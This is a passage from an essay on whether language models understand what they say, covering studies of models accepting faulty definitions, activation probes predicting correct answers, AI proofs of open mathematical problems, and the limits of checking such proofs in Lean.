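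*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a similar result that length can't explain, because the models only had to accept or reject definitions. The researchers had removed an essential part from some of the definitions. One described spare components that stay switched off "until a failure occurs", but didn't say that the failure must be in the main component. A model supplied the missing words in its reasoning and accepted the definition. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes a model mentioned the fault in its reasoning and still accepted the definition.

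### Private signs of a right answer

A model's activations might show whether it is about to answer correctly, even if its statements don't. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small models in *Masked by Consensus*. They recorded each model's activations after it read a question and before it answered, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the answer would be correct. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from the activations of a *different* model that had read the same question. If a model has privileged access to whether it will answer correctly, the probe trained on its own activations should do better.

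On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations predicted its success, but another model's activations usually predicted it about as well. The researchers suspected that this was because the models found the same questions easy. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a sign that Llama would succeed was usually also a sign that Qwen would.

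They therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the probes on a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, and this held in every comparison. In mathematics, these probes still had no advantage.

This makes sense if the private sign concerns memory. A model's own training determines which facts it has stored, and its activations may show whether it has found the one it needs. Its ability to solve a mathematical problem seems to depend more on the problem's difficulty, which another model can estimate equally well. The physics students who judged their understanding by their subject also had no private advantage.

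The study gives little reason to trust a model that says it understands a mathematical problem before trying it. But the main models were small, and the researchers read the activations before the model began to answer. A model that works on a problem for an hour can learn much more from its own attempts, as Wittgenstein's B did by silently working out the next number. The 5% advantage also came from the researchers' probe, and nobody has shown that the models' statements use the same information.

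### Proofs of open problems

Models that accept invented terms may still understand something. In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade (Willison, 2026). In October, OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), mathematicians with mixed feelings about the release, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems". The following month, a mathematician working with Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

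Critics used to have good reason to say that language models succeeded by exploiting shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how the model BERT did nearly as well as people on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers then discovered that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers, and when they removed these clues, BERT did little better than guessing. Such a shortcut can't explain a proof of an open problem, because the model had no answer to copy and a computer that checks the proof line by line doesn't accept it for containing the right sort of words. Mitchell and Krakauer wrote in 2023 that models lacked the concepts people use to reason and generalise robustly, but that judgement is now out of date, at least in mathematics.

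If understanding is an ability, these models understand a good deal of mathematics. Wittgenstein's pupil showed that he understood a series by continuing it correctly, and the models have produced correct mathematics that nobody had produced before. A model that proved a new theorem about prime numbers and then wrote that it didn't really understand prime numbers would be wrong, like the student who left the lecture on polygons sure they hadn't understood it. But ability can be limited to particular subjects. The same model might misuse an approximation in environmental science or explain a disease that doesn't exist, so its proofs don't support a general claim to understand.

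For those who think that grasping an idea is an experience, the proofs show much less. Bourget said he could calculate correctly with the number for the Sun's volume without grasping the size, and a model could presumably do the same with every number in a proof. Searle would say that the model is like the man in the Chinese room. Chalmers' argument that thought is possible without senses removes one reason to agree with Searle, but doesn't show that a model has any experience of understanding. We would ask a person whether they had that experience, but a model's answer is of little use because its makers can train it to say yes or no, and no test of performance would reveal which answer was true.

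### Checking without understanding

The proofs themselves raise the older question of how anyone can trust reasoning that nobody has taken in as a whole. People have this problem with their own work. The mathematician Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof of one theorem and still had "some small lingering doubts". In 2020 he challenged others to check it with Lean, the proof-checking language. Johan Commelin led a team that did so and had to make only minor corrections.

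Leibniz advised people to check their reasoning on paper instead of asking themselves whether they had an idea, and Lean works in much the same way. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step without relying on anyone's sense of understanding. Other programs can then check the proof independently, as Lean's creator, de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026). De Moura says that Commelin's team verified and even simplified Scholze's proof without fully understanding it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, since no researcher can personally check every result they rely on.

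But Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the statement in the code, which may not be what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that helps mathematicians learn Lean, gives an example that looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is never equal to *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, much as a fluent speaker accepts "the fastest motion".

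This slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. Slips that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, as with the imitation of Goldbach's conjecture that six proof-checking programs correctly accepted. Sometimes the code is about something else. Xena reports that of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw the paper and the words "checked in Lean" could easily have believed Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

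Somebody therefore has to understand the statement, which can take a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines, most of them written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions on the list. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code had defined one of those groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. The proof would not reveal the opposite mistake, because a list that let in too many groups would still contain all the right ones.

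Lean also allows definitions that nothing satisfies. If a user defines a greatest whole number as one that no other whole number exceeds, Lean will accept a proof that every greatest whole number is even and a proof that every one is odd. Since there are none, nothing can contradict either claim. Leibniz's "absolutely necessary beast" was a similar trick, and his demand for a real definition is still the remedy. Before relying on the definition, the user should have Lean check a proof that at least one thing fits it. A model that wrote the definition might claim to understand what a greatest whole number is, but it could not supply that proof.
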